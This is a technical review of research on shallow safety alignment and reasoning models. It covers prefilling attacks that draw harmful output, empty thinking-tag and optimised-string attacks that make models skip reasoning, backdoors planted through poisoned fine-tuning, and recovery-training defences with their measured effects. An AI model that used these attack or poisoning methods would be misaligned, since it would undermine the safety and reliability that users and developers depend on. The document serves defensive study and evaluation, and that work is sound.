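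The experiments instead use base-favored tokens, which are vocabulary entries to which the base model assigns a higher probability than the aligned model does. Bach and colleagues treat them as signs that safety training is incomplete. They compared Llama-3.1-8B with Llama-3-8B-Instruct on harmful requests with harmful openings, and on ordinary instructions. At the first three positions, they counted about 45 base-favored tokens in the harmful contexts and 30 in the ordinary ones. From position 15 onwards, the counts were 35 and 25. The most common ones were mostly punctuation, formatting marks and other structural tokens.

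These counts are hard to interpret. The two models come from different Llama releases, so some of the differences may have nothing to do with safety training. More fundamentally, a token becomes base-favored when training lowers its probability. If training cuts the probability of a complying token from 0.80 to 0.01, that token is base-favored because the training worked. Since probabilities add up to 1, some tokens must be base-favored whenever the two models' probabilities differ.

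Bach and colleagues also tested whether penalising these tokens prevents harmful output. While Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct generated its reply, they subtracted

α(base logit − aligned logit)

from the logit of each base-favored token, with α controlling the strength. With four tokens prefilled, the attack success rate for harmful output fell from 47.5% to 0.2%. Scores on most general benchmarks changed by only one or two percentage points, although one, ToxiGen, fell from 53.3% to 48.6%.

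The penalty exaggerates differences between the aligned model and the base model, so it would be zero wherever the two agreed. Its success suggests that training had also affected later positions. At least shortly after the prefilled tokens, the aligned model seems to have already leaned towards safety, but too weakly to change most of the replies that the attack made harmful.

To avoid running two models at once, Bach and colleagues developed a fine-tuning method called targeted completion. It combines 330 harmful request-and-reply pairs with 5,000 mathematics examples. On the harmful pairs, it penalises large logits for the 100 tokens that the base model favours most. The model also learns from a "teacher" whose logits are 1.2 times the aligned model's minus 0.2 times the base model's. Human judges then assessed replies to 384 AdvBench requests with longer prefilled openings.

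| Model | Harmful output before | Harmful output after | MMLU before | MMLU after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 23.0% | 0.5% | 45.0% | 44.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 90.1% | 14.8% | 68.0% | 68.9% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | 85.9% | 44.3% | 71.8% | 71.8% |
| Qwen-3-8B-Instruct | 96.1% | 16.4% | 73.0% | 72.7% |

The method only slightly lowered scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. But its protection varied widely between models, and Qwen-2.5 still gave harmful output on nearly half the requests. Base-favored tokens became more frequent in all four models after the training, which Bach and colleagues read as confirmation that the penalty worked. But if safer models have more of these tokens, a high count can't be a reliable sign of incomplete safety training.

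The improvement from targeted completion doesn't establish gradient decay as the cause either, because the method trains the model on harmful replies, which ordinary safety training largely omits. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, the safety recovery examples proposed by Qi and colleagues reduced harmful output to 0.8%, almost as low as the 0.5% from targeted completion.

### Evidence that can separate the explanations

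In each of these explanations, ordinary training does too little to make a model change what it writes after a harmful start. The explanations differ on whether the cause is the choice of training examples, the predictability of the text or the distance from the beginning of the response.

Diffusion language models offer one test, because they don't write from left to right. They start with an entirely blank reply and fill in tokens at any position over a series of steps. In *Beyond Token Positions*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) inserted a short phrase of agreement at different points in a 128-token reply before generation began. The aligned version of the diffusion model LLaDA-8B normally gave harmful output for 1.29% of requests. The rate rose to 93.93% with the phrase at the start, 51.12% with it a quarter of the way through and 29.71% with it three quarters of the way through.

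Placing a refusal phrase at the start had the opposite effect on LLaDA's base model, cutting harmful output from 86.26% to 7.67%. The same shortcut is therefore available without left-to-right generation, which counts against any explanation that depends entirely on left-to-right training. It is a weaker objection to a broader version of autoregressive consistency, since a diffusion model also fits new text to the text already in place. Wang and colleagues measured behaviour rather than training gradients, so their results can't show which process produced the weakness.

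*ShallowDefend* also provides evidence, because it trains a model to assess a request before deciding how to respond. The divergence between the trained model and an unaligned one was spread over the assessment, peaked near the token that states the decision, and then faded. The effect of training seems to have concentrated where the model decides what to do, even though that point was no longer at the start. This pattern fits Young's explanation based on harm information well. It also fits Lyu and colleagues' argument if the decision is hard to predict but the text after it is not. A fixed decline with position doesn't explain the pattern.

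A more direct experiment would record gradients by position during a base model's safety training and compare tokens that have the same probability at different positions. Their logit gradients should be the same size if predictability explains the effect, whereas later tokens should still produce smaller gradients in the weights if distance does. Refusals placed after long harmful openings would be an especially good test. If the first refusing token has a probability of 0.02, its logit gradient is 0.98 whatever its position.

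Young proposes another measurement, which compares two quantities after a harmful opening: the KL divergence from the base model and the probability that the model begins to refuse. Because all positions share the same weights, training the first tokens can also change later predictions in ways unrelated to harm. Young therefore predicts that late divergence can be well above zero while the chance of recovery stays close to the base model's. Lyu and colleagues' theorem instead implies that late predictions hardly change.

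Bach and colleagues' results for Llama-3.1-8B tend to support Young's prediction. The divergence fell from about 1.8 at the first positions to about 0.5 by around the twentieth. Although 0.5 is still far from zero, the aligned model gave harmful output for 90.1% of requests after long prefilled openings. Settling the question would also require measuring how often the base model recovers from the same openings.

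## How altered tags make a model skip its thinking

Zhu and colleagues suspected that thinking tags could steer a model the way a prefilled opening does. They expected that a reasoning model forced to start its reply with S E, an empty thinking block, would continue as if its thinking were finished and go straight to the final answer.

In their formal definition, a model π has the unthinking vulnerability if, for any input x, inserting the two tags makes it omit the thinking t and write the answer y directly:

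π(y | x ⊕ S ⊕ E) → y, with t = ∅.

The symbol ⊕ joins pieces of text, and ∅ means that t is empty. Normally the answer comes from P(y | x, S, t, E), so it can depend on everything in t. After the insertion, it comes from P(y | x, S, E).

Zhu and colleagues tested this by adding an empty thinking block to the chat templates of seven open models: four DeepSeek-R1 models of different sizes, Light-R1-7B, Open-R1-7B and QwQ-32B. They used the 30 problems of AIME 2024, a difficult American mathematics competition. Four models skipped their thinking every time, and the lowest rate among the other three was 90%. Those three don't meet the definition if it is read literally, because it requires the effect for every input, but it is more useful to treat the vulnerability as a matter of degree.

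With the original templates, the models' replies averaged between 11,000 and 15,000 tokens, and accuracy ranged from 32% to 73%. With the altered templates, length and accuracy each fell by about 78% on average, with individual falls of 63% to 97%. These are relative changes, so a drop from 50% accuracy to 11% is a fall of 78%.

Asking a model to skip its thinking works far less well than altering its tags. In an earlier version of *BoT*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ended each question with a request to answer without thinking. The request had no effect on QwQ or three DeepSeek-R1 models, but Marco-o1, another open reasoning model, skipped its thinking 56.2% of the time. Including ten worked examples in the prompt, five of them without thinking, also failed every time on the two smallest DeepSeek-R1 models.

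### Why forcing the start tag did not help

DeepSeek's revised template already writes the start tag S, so someone who can edit the template only needs to add the end tag E. With either template, the model then continues from x S E. On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, Zhu and colleagues got the smallest DeepSeek-R1 model to skip its thinking 99.2% of the time with the original template and 98.7% with the revised one.

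An attacker who can only send text has to get the model to write the missing tags. If x′ is the question with the attacker's string added, the probability of an empty block under the original template is

P(S | x′) × P(E | x′, S).

The forced start tag removes the first factor, so the attacker only has to bring about E. Zhu and colleagues' search for such strings succeeded on every problem with both templates, taking an average of 8.0 steps with the original and 10.2 with the revised one. Their backdoor also still worked with the revised template.

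The forced tag does help with a different problem, where a model sometimes fails to open its thinking unprompted. To resist altered tags, a model would need either to be less likely to write E straight after S or to continue differently once S E is in place. Thinking recovery alignment aims at the second.

### How far the comparison with shallow safety alignment goes

An empty thinking block resembles a prefilled harmful opening in that a few early tokens largely determine what follows. But the empty block removes the process that produces the intermediate results the answer depends on, whereas the prefilled opening removes a refusal, which is a decision the model can express in a few words at almost any point in a reply. A model that skips its thinking still attempts a correct answer, so the damage depends on how much working the problem needs. When Zhu and colleagues used a backdoor to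 make the four DeepSeek-R1 models skip their thinking, accuracy fell by 22% to 34% on MATH-500 but by 71% to 90% on the harder AIME problems.

The two weaknesses also relate differently to training. Safety training is supposed to prevent a model from continuing a harmful reply, whereas a reasoning model learns to move from E to the final answer. S E is unusual only because nothing comes between the tags.

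Shallow safety alignment is also a claim about where training changed a model's probabilities, which researchers can check by comparing the model with its base model. Zhu and colleagues measured only behaviour, but they suggest that a model with an empty thinking block falls back on the less thoughtful answers of the underlying language model. If so, the effects of reasoning training are largely confined to the thinking block.

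The lengths of the replies give some reason to doubt that the models skipped their thinking. After the template change, the seven models still wrote about 2,900 tokens per problem on average, even though the answer to an AIME problem is a whole number below 1,000. Much of that text must have been working of some kind.

### Reasoning that moves into the answer

Koh, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *‹/think› Doesn't Stop Reasoning*, studied methods that save computing time by inserting E once a model seems to have settled on an answer. They applied two such methods to four reasoning models on five sets of mathematics and science questions. QwQ-32B went on reasoning after the inserted tag and later wrote a second E in 34% of replies under the first method and 23% under the second. The 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model did so in 16% and 28% of replies, and the other two models in less than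 3%. No model did this when it had ended its thinking unprompted.

The text before the second E looked like the thinking that the method had cut off. In the eight affected AIME replies from DeepSeek-R1 under one method, the median length was 4,674 tokens before the second E and 463 after it. The word "wait", which these models often write when they reconsider a step, appeared a median of 22 times before the second E and not at all after it. Across all five sets of questions, the text before the second E tended to be longer when the method had cut more thinking (correlation 0.67).

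Koh and colleagues suspected that the inserted tag had too little influence on later tokens. A language model computes each new token by giving every earlier token an attention weight, and these weights come from a softmax over scores. The researchers added a constant α to the score of the inserted tag. If the tag's weight was w, it became

w e^α / (1 − w + w e^α).

Setting α = 4 raises a weight of 1% to about 36%. This setting cut the share of the DeepSeek-R1 model's replies with a second end tag from 16.3% to 3.8% and nearly halved the length of its answers. Boosting the token just before the tag had the opposite effect, which suggests that the tag itself matters, not just the tokens around it.

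Average accuracy rose slightly, from 73.3% to 75.1%. But on the MATH-500 problems where the model had originally kept reasoning, accuracy fell from 91.9% to 79.8%, so the extra reasoning had been useful. Simply banning a second end tag (E) didn't stop this, so a reply without one can still contain a lot of reasoning. Answers grew from an average of 1,252 tokens to 2,189, and accuracy dropped to 69.4%.

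Koh and colleagues also tested an empty thinking block, which is closer to what Zhu and colleagues did. These are averages over the five sets of questions:

| Model | Accuracy with thinking | Accuracy with empty block | Answer length with empty block | Replies with a second E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, 1.5B | 51.7% | 33.1% | 2,138 tokens | 3.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1, 14B | 76.9% | 57.7% | 1,004 tokens | 0.0% |
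| Qwen3-14B | 83.5% | 67.2% | 2,903 tokens | 0.0% |
| QwQ-32B | 83.1% | 79.7% | 4,794 tokens | 60.3% |

The first three models lost a lot of accuracy, as Zhu and colleagues would predict, but QwQ-32B lost very little. Its answers were almost as long as its thinking normally is (4,868 tokens), so it seems to have done the same reasoning there.

This is hard to reconcile with Zhu and colleagues' finding that the same model's accuracy on AIME fell by at least 46 percentage points. A drop that large on AIME alone would lower an average over five benchmarks by about 9 points, but Koh and colleagues saw a drop of only 3.4, so the choice of benchmarks probably does not explain the whole difference. Koh and colleagues also told every model to reason step by step, which may have led the models to reason in their answers, and left a blank line after the end tag, which Zhu and colleagues did not. Nobody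 has yet tested which of these differences matters.

In *When Can Large Reasoning Models Save Thinking?*, Rongzhi Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2025) also found that problem difficulty strongly affects whether a model keeps reasoning. They prefilled a closed thinking block with one sentence stating that the thinking was finished, then looked for signs of reasoning anywhere in the reply, such as checking a result or backtracking. On GSM8K, a set of primary-school problems, QwQ-32B went on reasoning in 26% of replies, the 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model in 6% and Qwen3-32B in 2%. On the 30 AIME problems, the same models went on reasoning in 28, 26 and 18 cases.

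QwQ-32B and that DeepSeek-R1 model both skipped their thinking on at least 90% of AIME problems in Zihao Zhu and colleagues' test. The two groups inserted slightly different text and also measured skipped thinking differently. *BoT* counts thinking as skipped when there are no tokens between the tags, even if the model reasons at length in its answer.

Rongzhi Zhu and colleagues found that the perplexity of the inserted sentence, a measure of how unpredictable its words are to the model, was an early sign of whether reasoning would resume. It was on average 19% to 42% higher when the model later resumed reasoning. Limiting attention to the question suppressed the reasoning in some cases but also made answers to difficult questions less accurate.

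*When to Continue Thinking* (2025) uses the same tendency to train a model to answer easy questions directly and recover its reasoning on harder ones. The survey *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) adds that skipping thinking can match normal thinking with far less computation if the model gets several attempts and only one has to be right. Zhu and colleagues' accuracy figures are averages over single attempts, so they are weak evidence about results with several attempts.

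Altered tags reliably shorten a model's output and usually make it less accurate, but they don't reliably stop it from reasoning, particularly on hard problems.

### Models with a no-thinking mode

Some developers, including Alibaba with its Qwen3 models, deliberately train a model to answer after an empty thinking block so that users can turn thinking off. Such a model can meet the definition of the unthinking vulnerability while working as intended. Whether the behaviour is a feature or a weakness depends on who inserted the tags, which can't be determined from the model's output.

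Even these models only partly stop reasoning. In *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) found that Qwen3-8B solved 63% of AIME 2024 problems with thinking on and 24% with it off. With thinking off, it still wrote an average of 4,062 tokens per problem. Using a second language model as a judge, they also found reasoning in 92% to 100% of the answers that three Qwen3 models gave with thinking off.

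To find the cause, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned copies of one base model on different data. A copy trained only on direct answers wrote an average of 430 tokens on MATH-500 problems and solved 53% of them. A copy trained on both direct answers and answers with thinking wrote 2,971 tokens in its no-thinking mode and solved 77%. Training on thinking had also changed how the model wrote its direct answers, which counts against the idea that an empty thinking block simply makes the model behave like an ordinary language model.

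The separation improved when the researchers trained the thinking mode first and added the no-thinking mode afterwards. Using different questions for the two modes and including a somewhat larger number of direct answers also helped. Together with a larger training set, these changes shortened no-thinking answers on MATH-500 from 1,085 tokens to 585 without reducing accuracy.

### Losing the thinking through ordinary fine-tuning

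A model can also start skipping its thinking without being attacked. Companies often fine-tune small reasoning models on their own questions and answers, which rarely include any thinking. The models can then gradually lose the ability to produce complete, non-empty thinking, an effect that gives *Reasoning-Trace Collapse* (Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang, 2026) its title.

The training loss shows how this can happen. If the software formats an example as S E y, fine-tuning makes the following quantity small:

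−log P(S | x) − log P(E | x, S) − log P(y | x, S, E).

The second term rewards the model for closing the thinking block as soon as it opens. Zhu and colleagues' poisoned examples had the same form, but they included a trigger and were mixed with normal examples. If the training data has neither a trigger nor normal examples, the model can learn to skip its thinking on any question.

Twist and colleagues fine-tuned four open reasoning models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on chemistry questions, using examples with either an empty thinking block or no tags at all. For Qwen3-8B and Nemotron-7B, the share of chemistry replies with valid thinking fell to 0% in both formats. Their accuracy rose to between 50% and 57%, so checking only the answers would not have revealed the loss of thinking.

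The damage sometimes spread to other subjects. After training with empty blocks, Qwen3-8B produced valid thinking on only 60% of GSM8K problems, and its overall accuracy was 80%. Its accuracy was 98% when it produced valid thinking, which implies about 53% on the rest ((0.80 − 0.60 × 0.98) / 0.40 ≈ 0.53). The two groups of problems may have differed in difficulty, but the model could still reason well when it produced valid thinking.

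The better format varied from model to model, and the models' default formats did not reliably protect them. Llama-R1-8B still produced valid thinking on all GSM8K problems after training with empty blocks, but on only 58% after training without tags. For Qwen3-8B, training without tags was safer.

A simple remedy is to keep the empty block in the example but exclude its tokens from the loss. This removes the first two terms above, so the model learns to answer after S E without learning to write S E. With this change, Qwen3-8B and Nemotron-7B kept high rates of valid thinking on mathematics and programming problems, and their rates on chemistry problems were much higher than after ordinary fine-tuning.

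Olmo-3-7B was harder to protect. It produced valid thinking on 69% of GSM8K problems with this remedy, but on only 22% after training on thinking written by GPT-5 mini, a method that had worked very well for Llama-R1-8B. In most of its failures, Olmo began thinking but never properly closed the thinking block, rather than skipping the thinking altogether. These outputs usually ended well before the length limit.

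## Thinking recovery alignment, or training on repaired starts

Thinking recovery alignment fine-tunes a reasoning model to go back and think when its reply begins with an empty thinking block. Zhu and colleagues adapted the idea from safety recovery examples, which begin with harmful content and then switch to a refusal. Their short description of the method leaves some choices unspecified that could change what the model learns.

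### The training data

The training set mixes two kinds of sample. In a normal sample, the reply has its usual form:

x → S t E y.

In a recovery sample, the reply starts with skipped thinking, gives part of an answer, and then begins again:

x → S E ŷ S t E y.

Here ŷ is the final answer cut off at a random point, while t and y are the original thinking and the complete answer.

For example, let x be the question "Pens come in boxes of 12. Ana buys 7 boxes and gives away 5 pens. How many does she have left?" The thinking t could be "7 × 12 = 84, and 84 − 5 = 79", and the answer y could be "Ana has 79 pens left." A cut after two words gives ŷ = "Ana has". Ordinary fine-tuning on the recovery sample makes each piece more probable, given all the text before it:

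| Text so far | Next piece | What the model learns to do |
|---|---|---|
| x | S | Open a thinking block |
| x S | E | Close the block without thinking |
| x S E | "Ana has" | Start answering without thinking |
| x S E ŷ | S | Break off the answer and reopen the thinking |
| x S E ŷ S | "7 × 12 = 84, and 84 − 5 = 79" | Think the question through after a false start |
| x S E ŷ S t | E | Close the block after thinking |
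| x S E ŷ S t E | "Ana has 79 pens left." | Give a complete answer that follows from the thinking |

The repair depends mainly on P(S | x, S, E, ŷ), the probability that the model reopens the thinking block after part of an answer. Normal samples contain only one S, so they never train this probability. After the block reopens, P(t | x, S, E, ŷ, S) determines whether the model thinks properly or writes something brief and closes the block again.

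The sample also trains P(E | x, S), the probability of skipping the thinking, and P(ŷ | x, S, E), the probability of answering without it. P(E | x, S) matters a great deal when nobody is attacking the model, but it doesn't matter when someone has edited the template to include an empty block, because the template has already supplied both tags.

### Random cuts and normal samples

Zhu and colleagues don't explain why they cut the answers at random points, but random cuts give the model practice reopening its thinking at many positions. If every ŷ were ten tokens long, the model could learn to reopen its thinking after exactly ten tokens and to carry on answering once past that point.

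They also affect how soon the model reopens. Suppose a complete answer has n tokens, and the cut is equally likely to leave 0, 1, 2, …, n of them. Among samples that have reached j answer tokens without reopening, the share in which S comes next is

1 / (n − j + 1).

For a nine-token answer, this share is 10% straight after the empty block, 20% after five tokens, 50% after eight and 100% at the end. A model that matched these shares would always reopen its thinking, but on average only after writing half of the answer. For a 400-token solution to a mathematics problem, that means about 200 tokens written without thinking.

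The training set needs normal samples because every reply in it would otherwise begin with an empty block. Let q be the share of recovery samples, in which x S is followed by E rather than by the start of some thinking. Even then, a model that fitted this data perfectly would skip its thinking at first on a share q of ordinary questions, then reopen it partway through the answer. Zhu and colleagues don't report q.

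### Whether the loss covers the empty block

Masking, which leaves chosen tokens out of the loss, can prevent this side effect. Twist and colleagues used it to protect models' thinking during ordinary fine-tuning. Without masking, the loss for a recovery sample is

−log P(S | x) − log P(E | x, S) − log P(ŷ | x, S, E) − log P(S | x, S, E, ŷ) − log P(t, E, y | x, S, E, ŷ, S).

Masking the false start removes the terms for the opening S, the premature E and the partial answer ŷ. The remaining terms train the model only to reopen its thinking and complete the reply properly.

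*To Think or Not to Think* doesn't say whether its recovery samples were masked. It describes everything after x as the response, and the usual fine-tuning loss, as Qi and colleagues write it, has a term for every response token. Zhu and colleagues used this loss to plant their backdoors in the February 2025 version of their paper, which did not yet include a defence. They may well have used it again for the defence, in which case the same samples trained the model both to skip its thinking and to recover.

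With masking, only the normal samples would train P(E | x, S), and they would lower it. The model would also learn to reopen sooner. Without masking, every token of ŷ trains the model to continue the answer at that position, which counteracts the samples in which the answer breaks off there. With masking, the first token after the false start that counts towards the loss is always S, so the optimal probability of reopening is 100% at every position where a cut can fall.

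In the nine-token example, masking would raise the ideal probability of reopening straight after the empty block from 10% to 100%, and cut the average length of the premature answer from 4.5 tokens to zero. Real fine-tuning, especially on a small dataset, would fall far short of these ideals, but the effect should go in the same direction. This would be easy to check by training two copies of a model on the same samples, one with masking and one without, then comparing how often each skips its thinking on ordinary questions and how much it writes under attack before reopening.

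Training a model to always reopen its thinking could break features that skip thinking on purpose, such as the empty block that Qwen3 users insert to turn it off. It would also interfere with the monitor that Zhu and colleagues built to save computation, which inserts an empty block when a question looks easy and closes the thinking early when it seems sufficient. On MATH-500, that monitor shortened the smallest DeepSeek-R1 model's output by 72%, while accuracy rose by 7.6% in relative terms. In recovery samples, the model never reopens its thinking after a non-empty block, so the training might not affect early closing. The empty blocks for easy questions would be harder to keep, since they look the same as an attacker's.

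### The result on DeepSeek-R1-1.5B

Zhu and colleagues tested the defence on one model, the 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. With the altered template, the model skipped its thinking in 100% of cases before the training and in 71.2% afterwards. The training helped slightly less against optimised strings and hardly at all against backdoors.

The chart with these results doesn't name the test set, but 71.2% is exactly 356 out of 500, which fits the 500 problems of MATH-500. The 30 problems of AIME 2024 don't fit, since 21 skips would be 70.0% and 22 would be 73.3%. If the test did have 500 prompts, the standard error is

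√(0.712 × 0.288 / 500) ≈ 0.020,

or about two percentage points. The 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 67% to 75%, so chance variation between prompts can't explain the improvement.

The 100% starting point is slightly uncertain, because the same paper elsewhere reports a skip rate of 99.2% (496 out of 500) for this model on MATH-500 with the altered template. Koh and colleagues also found that the same model, with no recovery training, wrote a second end tag in only 3.4% of replies after an empty block. Thinking in 28.8% of replies is a clear increase over both that 3.4% and the 0.8% implied by the lower skip rate.

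Training is a larger source of uncertainty. The confidence interval describes only one trained model, and a copy trained on different samples, or on the same samples cut differently, could recover much more or much less often. Zhu and colleagues report no error bars.

It is also unclear why the model recovered so rarely. Every recovery sample reopens the thinking at some point, so a model that had fully learned the pattern would have had a skip rate near zero. There may have been too few samples, or the unmasked tokens of ŷ may have taught the model to continue answering. The partial answers it wrote under attack may also have differed too much from those in the training data. Nobody seems to have tested these explanations.

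How the researchers counted recovery could also matter. Under this attack, the template inserts an empty thinking block before every reply, so they must have looked for thinking in a later block. They don't describe their rule, and a reply with only a few words of thinking might have counted the same as one that worked through the whole problem.

Accuracy is the most important missing result, because an attacker who makes a model skip its thinking on mathematics wants wrong answers. Other figures in the paper allow a rough estimate. The model normally solves 84.6% of MATH-500 problems. A backdoor that made it skip its thinking reduced this to about 66%, and an optimised string with the same effect reduced it to about 50%. If the altered template does similar damage, and the 28.8% of replies with restored thinking return to normal accuracy while the rest don't improve, accuracy under attack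 would rise from 66% to 71%, or from 50% to 60%. This is probably optimistic, because it assumes that thinking after a false start is as good as ordinary thinking.

The paper also doesn't report how the trained model behaves with its normal template. Zhu and colleagues did check how often the backdoored models still produced thinking on ordinary questions, and the backdoored version of this model did so on 96.8% of MATH-500 questions. The same check on the defended model would show whether the recovery samples had taught it to make false starts. They also don't give the number of recovery samples. For comparison, their backdoor training used 400 examples and three passes through the data.

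There are no results for the defence on larger models, DeepSeek's revised template or harmful requests. The experiment shows that training can make one small model start thinking again in some cases, but not that the model becomes more accurate or refuses more reliably.

### Wrong answers before the thinking reopens

A model may already have written something wrong by the time it reopens its thinking, and many applications display text as the model produces it. Someone who asked about Ana's pens might read "Ana has 74 pens", then see the model start thinking, and only later get the correct answer, 79.

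A model that doesn't think first can give a complete wrong answer in very few words. When Zhu and colleagues asked a model how many times the letter r appears in "strawberry", it thought for over 300 tokens and correctly answered three. With an empty thinking block, it answered two in a single sentence. Reopening the thinking after that sentence could correct the mistake, but too late for a program that had already taken the first number from the reply and acted on it.

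If the application treats everything after the first E as the answer, the user sees the partial answer, the second attempt at thinking and the complete answer run together. The application could avoid this by waiting for the whole reply and showing only the text after the last E, but the user would wait longer. Masking would help by encouraging the model to reopen its thinking before it had written much.

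The training data may also leave the model poorly prepared to correct itself. Judging by the notation, Zhu and colleagues seem to have cut the partial answer ŷ from the complete answer y. If so, the partial answer agrees with y whenever y is correct. During an attack, the model writes the partial answer without thinking, so it can be wrong. When it is wrong, the model has to contradict its own earlier words, which the samples don't show it how to do.

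Some cuts, repeated over many samples, could teach a model to justify its first answer instead of checking it. If ŷ is "Ana has 79", for example, the thinking that follows works towards a number the model has already given. A developer could reduce this risk by having the model answer questions after an empty block, cutting those answers at random points and following them with correct thinking. Some of the partial answers would then contain errors typical of that model.

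Related experiments suggest that models find it hard to correct a bad start. *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* (2025) reports that models could accurately identify unhelpful thoughts when asked, but struggled to recover when the same thoughts were inserted into their own thinking. Explicit cues to recover didn't remove the problem. Larger models were often more easily distracted by short, irrelevant thoughts than smaller models were.

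A premature answer differs somewhat from an unhelpful thought because it comes before the thinking has properly begun, but the result is still a reason not to assume that larger models would benefit more from recovery training. Rongzhi Zhu and colleagues and Koh and colleagues found that some models, notably QwQ-32B, often go on thinking after a closed block without any such training, so a test on larger models would need to compare each one with its own behaviour before that training.

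### Later methods for recovering from a bad start

There appears to be no published replication of thinking recovery alignment. Later researchers have mostly worked on flawed thinking rather than missing thinking. The closest successor is RECAP, from *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2025, revised August 2026). RECAP places misleading text at the start of the thinking and uses reinforcement learning to train the model to overcome it. The text leans towards complying when the request is harmful and towards refusing when it is harmless. The model gets a high reward only if it changes course before the final answer.

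For each prompt, the model writes several continuations. If continuation i receives reward Rᵢ, its advantage is

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of the rewards) / (standard deviation of the rewards).

Training makes a continuation's tokens more probable if its advantage is positive and less probable if its advantage is negative. If one of four continuations receives a reward of 1 and the others receive 0, the successful one has an advantage of about 1.73 and the others have −0.58. The sum in the training objective starts at the first token after the inserted text, so the model doesn't learn to write the misleading start itself. Zhu and colleagues don't describe this masking in their method.

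Peng and colleagues also mix these prompts with ordinary ones. They found that the share of prompts with misleading starts and the length of those starts control the trade-off between safety and unnecessary refusals. The share of recovery samples and the position of the cuts could matter as much in thinking recovery alignment, but Zhu and colleagues don't report varying them.

The experiments trained DeepSeek-R1 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters on 5,000 prompts: 1,000 harmful requests, 1,000 harmless requests likely to be refused, and 3,000 mathematics problems. Compared with the same reinforcement learning without misleading starts, RECAP improved safety by an average of 12.3% on openly harmful requests and 21.0% on jailbreaks, and raised helpfulness on harmless requests by 7.8%. The models kept their accuracy in mathematics. The results are averages over three runs.

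These results make it more plausible that training on bad starts can work in larger models without damaging their other abilities. They don't show that it works for skipped thinking, because RECAP's thinking block is open and already contains text. Applying the method to empty blocks would also require a different reward. RECAP scores the final answer, so a model that solved an easy problem without thinking would receive the full reward, and training would not encourage it to reopen the block.

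Reinforcement learning also needs some successes to reinforce, so RECAP discards a prompt if every continuation fails. A model that never reopens its thinking would therefore have nothing to learn from, even if reopening were rewarded. Recovery samples avoid this problem by showing the model what to write. A developer could use them first to make the model reopen its thinking sometimes, then use reinforcement learning to make it do so more often.

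*Self-ReSET* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that static data limits existing methods, which fine-tune models on expert-written reflections or adversarial openings. It proposes that models learn to recover from their own unsafe reasoning. The criticism also applies to recovery samples, because each ŷ is fixed before training begins, whereas the partial answers that a model writes under attack depend on the model and change as it is trained.

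It may also be possible to restore good behaviour without fine-tuning. *Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps Away* (2026) describes SafeThink, which steers a model back towards safety as it writes. In tests on reasoning models that accept images, accuracy on a visual mathematics benchmark was about the same with SafeThink as without a defence. A rival method that cuts the thinking short lowered accuracy by 15% on one model and 17.6% on another.

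A similar technique might restart skipped thinking, but it would have to run in the software around the model. Someone who downloads a model with a tampered template may not have that software, and the person who tampered with the template could remove the software too. A recovery habit trained into the weights would remain unless someone retrained the model.

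## How far thinking recovery carries over to other attacks

A defence carries over, or transfers, when it works in situations that its training examples didn't cover. Thinking recovery alignment, which trains a model to reopen an empty thinking block, could transfer in four senses:

- To new prompts: the model recovers on questions that weren't in the training set.
- To a new route to the same effect: the model recovers whether an altered template, a string added to the question or a backdoor made it skip its thinking.
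- To a different effect: the training also protects against something else, such as harmful output or planted errors in the thinking.
- To other models: the same training works on models of other sizes and families.

Zhu and colleagues tested three ways to make a model skip its thinking, using only the smallest DeepSeek-R1 model. They probably tested new prompts too, though they don't say where the questions in the recovery samples came from. They didn't test attacks with other effects.

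The attack's transfer was measured much more thoroughly than that of thinking recovery. Strings optimised on ten MATH-500 problems made the smallest model skip its thinking on 98.0% of the other 490 problems and on 96.7% of AIME problems. For the 32-billion-parameter model, the figures were 91.6% and 83.3%. Strings optimised only on the two smallest models still worked on that larger model for 75.2% of MATH-500 problems. An attacker can therefore reuse a string across questions and models, but there is no similar evidence that a defender can reuse the recovery samples.

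Resistance to an attack also may not carry over when the same attack arrives by a different route. *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* reports that larger DeepSeek-R1 models resisted an attack better than smaller ones when it was in the user's input, but not when it was in their own thinking.

### Optimised strings and backdoors

Recovery training reduced the rate of skipped thinking from 100% to 76.8% for optimised strings and to 98.2% for backdoors. The rate after training was 71.2% for the altered template.

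*To Think or Not to Think* puts the improvement at approximately 30% for both the template and the strings in its text. The chart shows falls of 28.8 percentage points for the template and 23.2 for the strings, so 30% is a reasonable rounding for the template but overstates the improvement for the strings.

The rates for strings and backdoors also fit a test set of 500 prompts, probably MATH-500. If so, the standard error of the 5.6-point gap between the template and the strings is

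√(0.712 × 0.288 / 500 + 0.768 × 0.232 / 500) ≈ 0.028,

or 2.8 points, if the two sets of results are independent. The gap is only about twice that, so it is weak evidence that optimised strings are harder to recover from.

The backdoor result may not be an improvement. The chart starts at 100%, but elsewhere Zhu and colleagues report a rate of 97.6% for the same model on MATH-500 with the default backdoor, which is triggered by a natural phrase. Other versions reached 100%, including one triggered by random tokens and one planted with DPO. Zhu and colleagues don't specify which version they used to test the defence. If it was the default, the model skipped its thinking slightly more often after recovery training than before. At best, the training restored thinking in nine replies out of 500.

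The paper also doesn't say whether the recovery training came before or after the poisoned training. The chart's labels suggest that it came after, in which case the experiment tested whether recovery training can remove an existing backdoor. Testing whether it can prevent one would require doing the recovery training first.

### Why a backdoor may survive

One possible explanation is that the recovery samples never include the trigger, z. The poisoned examples train the model to finish its answer after an empty thinking block when z is in the question. This lowers P(S | x, z, S, E, ŷ), the probability of reopening the thinking after a partial answer ŷ. The recovery samples raise P(S | x, S, E, ŷ), the same probability without the trigger. A model can fit both sets of examples by reopening its thinking only when z is absent.

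Optimised strings are different because the model was never trained to finish an answer after one. The search for a string only makes S E likely at the start of the reply. After S E, the text looks much like a recovery sample, except that the question contains the string.

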